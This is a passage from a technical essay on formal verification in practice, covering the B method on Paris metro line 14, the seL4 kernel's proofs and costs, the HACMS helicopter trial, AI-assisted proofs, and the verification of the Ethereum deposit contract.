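Matra used B only for the safety-critical part, about a third of the program by Abrial's estimate. This part runs and stops the trains and opens and closes the train and platform doors. Matra used conventional methods for the rest.

Even within the safety-critical part, B covers only sequential code. Each of line 14's computers runs its safety software as a single uninterruptible task that repeats every 350 milliseconds. The proof doesn't show that the task finishes in time, and it doesn't cover the basic software underneath, as RATP acknowledged in its 2001 presentation. The guarantee also depends on the translator from B to Ada being correct.

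Hardware faults need a separate defence. Dollé explains that Siemens used B to guard against errors in a program's design and a "coded processor" to guard against errors in its calculations. The processor attaches a check code to each value so that corrupted results can be detected.

A more serious gap lies between the model and the railway. In the toy example, a train is in exactly one block and moves when the program changes a variable. A real train can straddle two blocks, and the computer must estimate its position from beacons and wheel rotation. If the estimate is wrong, the array may mark a block FREE while the last carriage is still in it, even though both proofs above remain valid.

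Alstom faced this problem with Urbalis 400, a train-control product that it develops in B. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proofs showed that the software followed its specification, but not that the specified algorithm met the whole system's safety goals. In 2018, Alstom, CLEARSY and the University of Düsseldorf therefore built further models in Event-B, an extension of B for describing a whole system together with its surroundings. These models relate the trains' actual positions to the protected zones that the software calculates.

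CLEARSY had already done such an analysis for New York's Flushing line between 2010 and 2012. It proved that trains would not collide, derail on an unlocked switch or exceed their speed limits, provided the subsystems behaved as assumed. Much of the value came from writing those assumptions down and giving them to the people responsible for each subsystem. In 2016, Bonvoisin thought that RATP had almost mastered safety-critical software but was far from mastering the system level.

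The software also depends on data about each line, such as the track layout and speed limits. Line 14 was extended north in 2003 and south in 2007 while its software stayed the same, presumably because the engineers only had to change the data. Proving the program correct doesn't expose errors in that data, such as a wrong gradient or a missing switch.

RATP first checked its data with programs written for each project, which proved hard to maintain. It later adopted OVADO, a tool that evaluates rules written in B against the data, so a new line needs at most new rules. Siemens did the same with the tool ProB. In an early trial, Siemens engineers expected ProB to find three errors in deliberately corrupted data, and it found four. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* (Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, 2011) reports that a few minutes of computation replaced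 about a person-month of work for one such check.

### Why the method worked at this size

Train protection is unusually well suited to formal proof. Its central requirements are few and change little: trains must not collide, go too fast or open their doors in the wrong place. A train can also respond to most dangers by braking, while an aircraft in flight has no comparable safe state. The designers could therefore separate the safety functions from the rest of the automation and structure them simply, as one task repeated in a fixed cycle.

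The requirements for line 14 were also well prepared. RATP and Matra had a requirements document written specially for the line. The Roissy team instead adapted the one from a similar shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and Abrial reports that this caused problems that the team found only while building the model.

Funding and reuse mattered as much as the technical conditions. RATP financed the tools and made B a condition of the contract, so Matra did not have to justify the investment on one project's budget. Matra and its successor Siemens could then spread the cost over later lines. At Roissy they used a tool that does much of the refinement semi-automatically. The generated code was 84 percent longer than line 14's, yet the interactive proofs took about a third less effort.

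For New York's Canarsie line, which entered service with the new system in 2006, Siemens built on the framework it had developed for line 14. The job was harder because trains with and without the new equipment shared the track. Essamé and Dollé concluded that B was cheaper than conventional development once they counted everything from specification to validation. They based this on their experience at Siemens, so it may not hold for a company writing its first B model for a single product.

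Not every proof in B establishes a high-level property such as "no two trains in one block". According to a talk abstract on the Atelier B website, many industrial applications have no high-level properties to verify, and proof then mainly replaces unit testing. In those cases B gives much the same assurance as unit proof does at Airbus.

### Spread through the railways and the role of EN 50128

A map by Siemens Transportation Systems (2007) shows train-control projects using B in Paris, New York, Mexico City, Hong Kong, Caracas, San Juan, Barcelona and Budapest. Alstom's Urbalis 400 now runs on more than 100 lines. Both companies sell communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains report their positions by radio and can follow each other more closely than fixed blocks allow. CLEARSY's *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems* (2024) estimates that about 30 percent of radio-based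 metro systems worldwide use B, and lists the new Paris lines 15 to 18 as future users. Leuschel gives the same share but credits CLEARSY for it, so the figure rests on a single source that has a stake in B.

The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, encouraged this spread but did not start it, because its first edition appeared in 2001, three years after line 14 opened. The standard "highly recommends" formal methods for software at safety integrity levels 3 and 4, the two strictest. Ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues at one point describe the methods as mandatory at the highest level, but Bonvoisin points out that the standard also accepted processes based entirely on testing.

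When RATP began renewing its older lines, European procurement rules prevented it from requiring B, because only Alstom and Siemens used the method in the early 2000s and the requirement would have excluded their competitors. RATP's tenders instead asked for B or another method of equivalent proving capacity, and bidders had to demonstrate the equivalence. Some suppliers chose tools that generate code from graphical models without proving anything about the code.

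RATP responded by providing a proof tool, PERF. Ansaldo used it to validate the trackside controller of line 3, and Thales used it for interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Neither had to change how it developed its software. RATP found that replacing validation tests with such proofs, done after development, cut the total validation workload by roughly 25 percent. The first application of PERF costs about as much as conventional validation, and the savings come when the software changes and engineers can rerun the proof.

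An interlocking prevents a signal from clearing a train until the switches on its route are locked in position and no conflicting route is set. The problem is finite, which makes model checking attractive, but state explosion limited early model checkers to small stations. Most safety properties depend on a small part of the layout, and newer tools exploit this. Many also use induction, which proves that every step preserves a property without visiting every reachable state. Railways in Sweden, Norway, Britain and the United States have used commercial tools of this kind on real interlockings.

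EN 50716, published in 2023, is replacing EN 50128 and extends the rules to software on rolling stock. Ter Beek and colleagues report that it still recommends formal methods but puts more weight on modelling, including models without proofs. They also find that B is now used less to develop software outside the railways, and cite the expertise it requires and the cost of completing every proof.

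## The seL4 operating-system kernel: the cost of a complete proof

The proofs for line 14 covered the train-protection program but not the basic software it runs on. On most computers, that software includes a kernel, the part of the operating system that has full control of the hardware. The kernel stops programs from reading or overwriting each other's memory, so one bug in it can expose everything on the machine.

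seL4 is a kernel that researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) designed with a proof in mind. It is a microkernel, which means that it manages only memory, threads (the sequences of instructions that programs run), messages and access rights. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. This kept the kernel to about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* dates the completion of the functional correctness proof to 29 July 2009 and calls seL4 the first kernel with a machine-checked proof of its code.

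### Three descriptions of one kernel

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels in the proof assistant Isabelle. The abstract specification (4,900 lines) defines what each operation does. The executable specification (13,000 lines) adds data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code, which a tool translates into Isabelle.

The team first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and translated it automatically into the executable specification. They then wrote the C version by hand, partly because Haskell programs need support software much larger than the kernel. Because they did not generate the C code with a translator, as developers do in B, it needed its own proof.

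The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how the levels differ. In simplified notation:

```
abstract:    switch to any thread that is ready to run, or idle

executable:  for each priority, from highest to lowest:
                 for each thread in that priority's queue:
                     if it is ready:  switch to it and stop
                     otherwise:       remove it from the queue
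             if no thread was ready:  idle
```

A refinement proof uses a relation between the states of two levels, much like the gluing invariant in B. For every step the lower level can take, the upper level must have a matching step that leads to a related state. Suppose the high-priority queue contains X, which is waiting for a message, followed by Y, which is ready, and a lower queue contains Z, which is also ready. The executable scheduler removes X from its queue and switches to Y. The abstract scheduler may choose Y, Z or idling, so the steps match. If the programmer had left out the readiness test, the kernel would switch to X, which the abstract scheduler can't do, and the proof would fail.

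The 2009 theorem did not guarantee that urgent threads run first, because the team left the scheduling policy open in the abstract specification. That specification lets the scheduler idle at any time, so even a scheduler that always idled would satisfy it.

The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The proof assumes that user programs can do anything the hardware permits, so it also covers malicious programs. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always finishes every call.

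The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement. Many concern capabilities, which are tokens that give a program specific rights to a kernel object. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, nothing may still refer to its old contents. seL4 checks this by quickly testing whether the block's capability has any descendants. A chain of invariants about all of memory shows that this local test is enough.

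Student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in seL4's C code before the proof of that code began in earnest. The proof revealed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one place, the code compared the interrupt controller's output with zero, although the controller signals "no interrupt" with 255. Because the first 16 defects were found through ordinary use, these numbers don't show how the proof would have compared with an aviation-style test campaign.

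### Security and machine code

Functional correctness doesn't by itself show that the specification is secure. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes further proofs that a program can't change data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without permission.

Because refinement preserves integrity, proving it for the short abstract specification also establishes it for the C code. The proof took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team estimates a direct proof on the C code would have taken.

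Confidentiality is harder to prove because code can conform to its specification at every step and still leak a secret. This happens when the specification allows either of two results and the secret determines which one the code produces. The team had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and update the existing proofs, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months they spent on confidentiality. The result doesn't cover timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long its own operations take. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work on that problem, which relies on a new contract between hardware and software.

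Another proof shows that the compiled kernel matches its C source. CompCert's proof covers a compiler, while the seL4 tools verify the particular output of an ordinary compiler, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The work took about two person-years and found no genuine compiler bugs.

### Assumptions and supported processors

The proofs still assume that the hardware, assembly code, cache management and boot code are correct. According to Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group that developed seL4, the boot code is about 1,200 lines of C, so the 2009 proof covered about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines.

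Coverage also depends on the processor. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and its more recent news give this picture for late 2026:

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Sources differ |
| 64-bit Intel x86 | Yes, without the fast path for messages | No | No |

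Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports a proof of the compiled code for RISC-V, but the seL4 Foundation's list doesn't include one. Each entry on the list applies only to particular boards and settings. A 2024 Foundation presentation counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified. None of the proofs covers the hardware that restricts which memory a device may access. Without that restriction, a device with direct memory access could overwrite the kernel.

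Several recent security fixes concern these gaps. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) corrected a crash that any program with certain common capabilities could trigger, but only in unverified x86 configurations. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm, which has the most complete set of proofs. For version 17.0.0, later in 2026, developers audited code that the proofs don't cover, and the Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues. Anyone who chooses seL4 for its proofs therefore has to check that they apply to the exact configuration in use.

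### The cost of the proofs

In their 2014 paper, Klein and colleagues break down the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and programming of the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof linking the two specifications | 8 |
| Proof linking the C code to the executable specification | 3 |
| Proof of the fast path for messages | 0.4 |
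| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof of the compiled code | 2 |
| Specification and proof for setting up systems on the kernel | 2 |

Proving the kernel's functional correctness took about nine times as much work as developing the kernel, or about five times if work on reusable tools is excluded. The proof came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for each line of C. Proofs of additional properties brought the total to 480,000 lines by 2014. Lewis (2024) puts the total at more than a million lines, after the proofs were extended to more processors and features.

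Klein and colleagues calculate that the kernel and its functional correctness proof cost $362 per line of code. That implies about $3.1 million in total, or $139,000 per person-year. They estimate that a second kernel would need only 8 person-years, or $127 per line, because the tools and experience already exist. The security proofs added $78 per line.

They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest assurance level in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating computer security. (The 2009 paper gave $10,000, which the later one corrects as a typo.) Even EAL7, the highest level, doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code. The comparison favours seL4, but it compares a research group's labour costs, without any certification, with a rough figure for certified industrial products. A closer comparison is Pistachio,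 an unverified microkernel that another university group had developed a few years earlier. seL4 cost only two to three times as much, according to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team.

The effort of proof can grow faster than the system. Every kernel operation has to preserve every invariant, so doubling both can quadruple the number of cases to prove. In 2015, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues measured about 15,000 lemmas from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects, and found that proof length also grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement, counting the definitions it relied on. Earlier work by the group had found that effort rises in proportion to proof length, so there is a strong reason to keep a verified kernel small.

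### The cost of changing verified code

After each change to the kernel, a server reruns all the proofs and reports which parts no longer hold. People then have to repair those parts. The 2014 paper gives four examples:

| Change | Size of the change | Work to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day to implement | 2–3 days |
| New system call combining existing ones | A day to design and implement | About a week at most |
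| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 37% more Haskell code, 12% of existing code modified | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

A reply capability lets a program answer one message and then disappears. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only in a few carefully controlled places. With the addition, it also created them while delivering messages. This broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proofs took 17 percent of the original proof effort. The effort of repairing proofs after a change therefore depends more on how many invariants relied on the old behaviour than on how many lines changed.

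The effort of verification influences which improvements reach the verified kernel. In 2014, its fast path delivered a message in 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the gain didn't necessarily justify the work.

The largest new feature so far, support for mixed-criticality systems, lets urgent and less important real-time tasks share a processor. In 2026, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, completed the functional correctness proof for this version on RISC-V. The Foundation says the proof took years, and the equivalent proof for 64-bit Arm is still in progress. Klein and colleagues point out that verification also saves developers from fixing implementation bugs, which takes up much of their time on ordinary software.

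### A helicopter under attack

A kernel does little by itself, so its proof is useful mainly if it protects the unverified programs that run on it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

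The helicopter's flight computer controls the motors, and its mission computer communicates with the ground and processes camera images. The original mission software was one large application running on Linux. In 2013, the Red Team, a group of professional attackers hired by DARPA, broke in and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They first moved the whole Linux system into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on seL4. This added no security, because an attacker inside Linux could still reach everything that mattered. They then split the software across separate virtual machines, with narrow channels between them. Next, they rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management functions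 as small programs that run directly on seL4, and left the camera software in its Linux virtual machine. Finally, they assessed the security of the whole design.

seL4's integrity proof matters at the boundary of the camera's virtual machine. The camera software can send data to the mission manager, which checks it, but it has no access to the encryption keys or to other programs' memory. An attacker who takes over the camera's copy of Linux can send false images but can't issue flight commands. This depends on giving each program the right capabilities, and a real system has tens of thousands of them. A tool called CAmkES therefore generates the configuration from a diagram of the components, together with a proof that the two agree.

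The Red Team then attacked the new system. They had all the code and documentation, as well as full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. Quanta Magazine (2016) reports that in six weeks they failed to disrupt the helicopter's operation. In February 2017, the helicopter was attacked in flight by rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. According to DARPA, two test pilots were on board. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely.

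Boeing had changed the architecture, the kernel and much of the critical code at the same time, so the trial can't show how much the proofs contributed to the striking before-and-after difference. An unverified microkernel with the same architecture might also have held out for six weeks. As long as the proofs' assumptions hold, they give a reason to expect that an attacker with more time would not break the isolation either.

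Much of the system remained unproved. The communication, encryption and mission-management programs were written in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. The link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole aircraft was an informal argument that didn't cover radio jamming. Klein and colleagues also note that the approach works only for properties that follow from which components can communicate. seL4 would still deliver a wrong command from the mission manager. When the critical functions are small and separable, though, about 10,000 lines of verified code can limit the effects of faults in a far larger unverified system, at a much lower cost than verifying everything.

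### Deployments and multicore support in 2026

Several organisations now use or test seL4 in this way. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) contain a report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on ten years of work with the kernel, including real-world deployments. ABB has evaluated it for control systems in energy and transport. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory have built a satellite software platform on it. The engineering firm DornerWorks is adding a virtual machine to that platform so that satellite developers can move old flight software onto it one program at a time, much as Boeing did.

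The proofs cover only a kernel running on a single core, which is a serious limitation on multicore processors. seL4 can run on several cores if they take turns in the kernel, but UNSW researchers report that the lock this requires adds about 50 percent overhead to critical operations. They favour a multikernel, which runs an independent copy of seL4 on each core. In 2024, Lewis presented a plan to verify this design while reusing as much of the existing proof as possible. The Foundation does not yet list a verified multicore configuration.

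### AI and the cost of kernel proofs

In early 2026, three research projects tested language models on seL4 theorems that had already been proved. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents AutoReal, which writes a complete proof from a theorem and its context. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) proposes one step at a time and discards steps that lead to a counterexample. *PROMISE* (2026) used 223 theorems as its test set. Isabelle checks every proof, so a model's mistakes waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted. The seL4 Foundation's announcements of the proofs completed in 2026 do not mention AI. In a DARPA-funded project led by Collins Aerospace, engineers are also using AI agents to design, program and test systems that run on seL4.

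The clearest sign that AI could change how much work verification takes comes from another kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The project took 102 days, including the development of a new proof framework. If both authors worked on it full time, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 20.5 person-years for seL4's functional correctness proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper.

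The xv6 proof covers multiple cores, boot code and assembly code, which the seL4 proofs leave out. But it doesn't rule out one process learning another's data, as seL4's confidentiality proof does except for leaks through timing. The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code, ten times seL4's ratio in 2009. A proof of that size would be very expensive for people to maintain. AI may make maintenance manageable too, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already ported the whole development from Rocq to Lean.

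## The Ethereum deposit contract: a proof of the deployed bytecode

seL4's developers keep extending their kernel and repairing its proofs. Nobody can alter the Ethereum deposit contract, which has run unchanged since 14 October 2020, so its developers had to get it right before they released it.

The contract takes deposits from people who want to help run Ethereum. Their computers, called validators, propose new blocks of transactions and vote on each other's blocks. To set up a validator, its owner locks up a stake, normally 32 ether (Ethereum's currency), and the network can confiscate part of it if the validator cheats. The beacon chain, which keeps track of the validators, began as a separate blockchain, and people joined it by sending ether to the deposit contract. The beacon chain could not start until the contract had received at least 16,384 deposits of 32 ether, according to Ryan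 (2020), *eth2 quick update no. 19*.

With each deposit, the owner supplies the validator's public key, the withdrawal account and a signature. The contract checks the amount and the format, writes the details to a public log and adds their hash to a Merkle tree.

### Updating the fingerprint one deposit at a time

A hash function H turns data into a short number, here 256 bits long, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same number. A Merkle tree uses H to summarise a list. Each leaf holds the hash of one item and each node above holds the hash of its two children, so the root at the top depends on every item. If a tree of height 2 contains three deposits with hashes a, b and c, the fourth leaf is still 0 and the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, 0)).

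Computers on the early beacon chain did not have to be connected to the older chain, but they could use the root to check that the deposits listed in a block were genuine, as eth2book.info's *The Deposit Contract* explains.

The contract's tree has height 32, which gives it about 4.3 billion leaves. Recomputing the root from all of them would take about 4.3 billion hashes, and Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, for every step of a computation. The contract therefore uses an incremental algorithm that stores only one value per level, in an array called branch:

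```
deposit(v):
    count := count + 1
    size := count;  i := 0
    while size is even:
        v := H(branch[i], v)
        size := size / 2;  i := i + 1
    branch[i] := v

root():
    r := 0;  size := count
    for each level i, from the leaves up:
        if size is odd:  r := H(branch[i], r)
        otherwise:       r := H(r, zero[i])
        size := size / 2, rounded down
    return r
```

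The constants in the array "zero" are the hashes of empty parts of the tree: zero[0] is 0, zero[1] is H(0, 0), and so on. In a tree of height 2, three deposits have this effect:

| Deposit | Count in binary | Value written | Root afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 01 | branch[0] := a | H(H(a, 0), H(0, 0)) |
| b | 10 | branch[1] := H(a, b) | H(H(a, b), H(0, 0)) |
| c | 11 | branch[0] := c | H(H(a, b), H(c, 0)) |

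After the third deposit, root() starts with 0 and a size of 3. Since 3 is odd, it computes H(c, 0) and reduces the size to 1. The size is still odd, so root() combines branch[1] with the result and gets H(H(a, b), H(c, 0)), as it should.

Each deposit writes only one value in the array, however tall the tree is. The value at level i summarises a full group of 2^i deposits, and root() reads it only when digit i of the binary deposit count, counted from the right starting at 0, is 1. Adding one to the count turns exactly one 0 into a 1 and any 1s to its right into 0s. Digits further to the left stay the same, and so do the groups they stand for, so the contract needs a new value only at the level where the 0 became a 1. For example, when the count goes from 01 to 10, the contract needs a new value at level 1 and no longer needs the one at level 0.

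The real contract thus keeps 32 changing values, 32 constants and a counter instead of a tree with 8.6 billion nodes. Odd-numbered deposits, half of the total, need no hashing in the tree. But the code no longer looks like the definition of a Merkle tree, and it is not obvious that it computes the right root.

### From the algorithm to the bytecode

The Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of Ethereum's development, paid the company Runtime Verification to formally verify the deposit contract. Park, Zhang and Rosu describe the work in *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* (2020). They divided the verification into a proof about the algorithm and a proof about the bytecode.

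*Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Contract (Part I)* (Park, 2019) gives the first proof, which shows that the incremental algorithm computes the same root as the slow, obvious one. Suppose a tree of height h has received m deposits, with m less than 2^h. Then root() returns the root of the full tree whose first m leaves hold those deposits in order and whose other leaves are 0. This specification is much simpler than the program, so it is easy to check that it states the intended property.

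The developers had written about 100 lines of Vyper, a contract language that resembles Python. The compiler turned them into about 3,000 instructions for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the simple computer that every node of the network simulates. The Foundation did not accept a proof about the source code alone, because it did not consider the compiler mature enough. Contract developers still have no equivalent of CompCert. According to Vyper's *Deep Verification*, no widely used contract language yet has a complete chain of proofs from source code to bytecode.

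Park and colleagues reasoned about the bytecode using KEVM, a formal semantics of the EVM. It defines mathematically how every instruction changes the machine's state, including the stack, memory, the contract's permanent storage and the remaining gas. KEVM is written in K, a framework that can turn the definition of a language into a prover for programs in that language.

Park and colleagues wrote a claim about the bytecode for each step of the algorithm. For the loop in deposit(), the claims look roughly like this:

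```
at the top of the loop, size even:
    the machine returns to the top of the loop with
    v = H(branch[i], v), size halved and i increased by 1

at the top of the loop, size odd:
    the machine leaves the loop and stores v in branch[i]
```

Each claim covers a limited number of instructions, so the prover can follow the bytecode from one point to the other using symbols in place of numbers. It doesn't need to analyze the whole loop, because the proof of the algorithm already covers it. Park and colleagues then showed by hand that the bytecode's steps match the algorithm's, a refinement like those for line 14 and seL4.

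The specification also covers details that the algorithm leaves out, such as the byte order of the results and the exact contents of the log. It requires the contract to reject invalid calls, and to accept every valid deposit if the caller supplies enough gas.

### Bugs in the contract and in the compiler

Park and colleagues found one bug in the algorithm itself. They had read the code and thought it was correct, but they could not complete the proof. The bug appeared only when the tree was full. In the example of height 2, a fourth deposit makes the count 100 in binary. root() uses only the last two digits, which are both 0, and returns H(H(0, 0), H(0, 0)), the root of an empty tree. The developers fixed the bug by refusing the deposit that would fill the tree. Nobody could have triggered it in practice, since the tree had 4.3 billion leaves, each deposit must contain at least one ether,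 and there were fewer than 130 million ether.

A second bug could have cost depositors their money. A valid call to deposit() was 356 bytes long, but the contract also accepted a malformed call of 196 bytes and recorded garbage data as the deposit. That data would later fail the beacon chain's signature check, so the sender would lose the ether. The source code checked the length of each argument, but the compiler had not generated the checks that the arguments were present. The developers added a checksum to the call, and the contract now recomputes it and rejects any deposit that does not match.

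The compiler also introduced a bug in the function that returns the number of deposits. The result ended in the byte 0x20 instead of 0x00, which could have caused problems for other contracts that read it. Park and colleagues point out that they could not have found this bug in the source code.

The last bug was that Vyper attached a fixed amount of gas to a built-in operation that copies memory. If a later Ethereum upgrade had made that operation require more gas, every deposit would have failed, no matter how much gas the sender offered, and nobody could have repaired the contract.

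The proof missed this bug at first because the specification covered only the gas prices of the time. The contract's developers noticed the omission when they reviewed the specification, very late in the project. Runtime Verification explains in a blog post with the same title as the paper that it asked the Vyper team for a compiler release with only the fix, so that the new bytecode would differ as little as possible from the bytecode it had already verified. The project led to four compiler bug reports in total.

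The verification took 7 person-weeks, 2 for the algorithm and 5 for the bytecode, not counting discussions with the developers. About a fifth of the bytecode work went into redoing proofs after bug fixes. The engineers had doctorates in formal methods and more than two years of experience with contracts. The contract has 100 lines of source code, so the effort was about a third of a working day per line. This is close to the figure for seL4's functional correctness proof, excluding the effort spent on its reusable tools.

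### The rewrite in Solidity

The Vyper contract was never used. In June 2020, the Ethereum Foundation announced a version in Solidity, the most common contract language. In *eth2 quick update no. 12*, Ryan (2020) called it more secure and cited concerns about the Vyper compiler. The Solidity version was almost a line-by-line translation, so Runtime Verification could reuse most of its specification when it verified the new bytecode.

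The developers then released a second version in August, with changes to the licence and other metadata. eth2.0-specs' *Deposit Contract*, the documentation for the source code, states that they compiled this version with Solidity compiler 0.6.11. The software developer Status repeated the compilation and got exactly the bytecode that is on the blockchain.

However, Baek (2026) points out in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* that Runtime Verification had verified bytecode from version 0.6.8 of the compiler. The proof therefore applies to the deployed contract only if the newer compiler introduced no error. The newer compiler very likely introduced none, but the point of verifying bytecode was to avoid trusting a compiler.

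### Cassez's proof in Dafny

Park and colleagues checked only the main lemmas of the algorithm's proof by machine and did the rest on paper. Cassez (2021) writes in *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* that the machine-checked part did not contain a definition of a Merkle tree. Cassez completed a fully machine-checked proof in October 2020, shortly before the beacon chain started.

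Dafny is a programming language with a built-in deductive verifier. Cassez wrote recursive functions that follow a path from a leaf to the root, and proved by induction that they agree with the definition of a Merkle tree. Cassez then used these functions to write the invariants for the contract's loops. In root(), for example, the invariant is that finishing the computation recursively from the current values would give the correct root. When the loop ends, nothing remains to compute, so r must be the correct root.

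The proof confirmed that the algorithm is correct for any hash function and any height. Cassez also proved that one line of the Solidity code can never run. The code limits the number of rounds in the deposit loop, and after the loop the developers had added a line that should never run, "just to be safe", according to a comment in the code. The deposit count always lies between 1 and 2^32 − 1, so at least one of its 32 binary digits is 1, and the loop stops at the first such digit. Cassez presents this as a new finding, although Park and colleagues had also noted that such a digit always exists.

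Cassez also showed that the initial contents of the branch array don't matter, because the contract writes each value before using it. Neither result exposed an error. The results would have allowed slightly simpler code, but the deployed contract keeps the original version.

This proof took 12 person-weeks, six times as long as Park and colleagues spent on the algorithm. It consists of about 3,500 lines of Dafny, nearly 90 percent of which are proofs and definitions used only in proofs. The difference in time gives some idea of how much work it takes to have a machine check every step, though the two projects also differed in method and generality. Cassez did not verify the bytecode, so nobody had yet connected a complete proof of the algorithm to the code on the blockchain.

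### A proof of the deployed bytes

Baek closed that gap in October 2026 with a Lean proof that covers both the algorithm and the 6,358 bytes of bytecode that the network runs.

Park and colleagues had proved what happens within a single call. Baek's theorem also covers any sequence of valid blocks after the contract is deployed, including failed transactions and calls from other contracts. After those blocks, the contract's storage contains exactly the deposits that succeeded, in order, and the count and root are correct.

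AI agents wrote this proof and those for seven other pieces of Ethereum bytecode in fifteen days. Baek directed them for an estimated 60 to 75 hours in total and says the main difficulty was making sure that each theorem meant what it should. For example, an early version of the deposit theorem assumed that certain contracts which Ethereum calls in every block contain no byte that could stand for a call to another contract. One of them does contain such bytes, as part of its data, so the theorem was valid but did not apply to the real network. Baek proved that the assumption was false and replaced it.

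The new theorem uses the rules that Ethereum has followed since May 2025, but the contract has been receiving deposits since 2020. To apply the theorem to the live contract, someone would have to rebuild the tree from the log of all past deposits (2,565,727 by 7 October 2026) and compare it with the contract's storage. Baek has not done this computation, though it is finite and the data are public.

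### Why this contract suits formal proof

The deposit contract is close to the best case for formal verification. It is short and has a single purpose. Its central requirement was already stated precisely in the standard definition of a Merkle tree, whereas engineers usually have to work out such a specification from informal documents.

The Solidity version also calls no outside code during a deposit except Ethereum's built-in SHA-256 hash function. An untrusted contract therefore has no chance to call back into it before the deposit finishes, and its result does not depend on prices or on other contracts' balances. None of its functions pays out ether, so the proof doesn't have to cover who may withdraw ether or how much.

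Finally, the contract can't change, so the developers had to repeat proofs only until its release. Upgradeable contracts often need new proofs for each version.

### What a bug could cost

The deposit contract held 77.85 million ether, worth just over $256 billion, on 17 January 2026, according to SanSights' *Ethereum's POS Deposit Contract Closing In On Holding Half of Entire Supply!* (2026). By February it held about 80.95 million, according to Everstake's *Ethereum's Historic Staking Milestone* (2026). The dollar value depends heavily on the price of ether. Miller (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation Expands Staking Strategy with Significant ETH Investment*, values 45,034 ether at about $93 million in early April, or about $2,065 each. At that price, February's balance would be worth about $167 billion.

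A thief could not steal this money through a bug in the contract, because the contract has no means of sending it. When a validator withdraws its stake, the network credits ether to the validator's owner elsewhere and leaves the contract's balance unchanged. If the owner withdraws 32 ether and deposits it again, the contract's balance rises by another 32. eth2book.info's *Part 2* therefore recommends treating the whole balance as burned and excluding it from Ethereum's supply.

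The value at stake lies in new deposits and in the records the contract produces. A bug like the one involving malformed calls could destroy the ether in individual deposits, and one like the gas bug could stop new deposits. The worst bug would let someone log a deposit without paying for it. The beacon chain would then credit a stake that did not exist, and the attacker might later withdraw it as real ether. The proofs address this danger by showing that each successful deposit writes the correct log entry.

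The log now matters more than the tree because, as Baek explains, the beacon chain has taken deposits directly from the log since an upgrade in May 2025, without checking them against the root. The incremental algorithm that made the contract so hard to verify therefore no longer protects new deposits, though it will keep running as long as the contract does. Baek has proved that a single deposit produces the right log entry, but has not yet proved that the log of a whole history of deposits matches them one for one.

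### What the proofs assume

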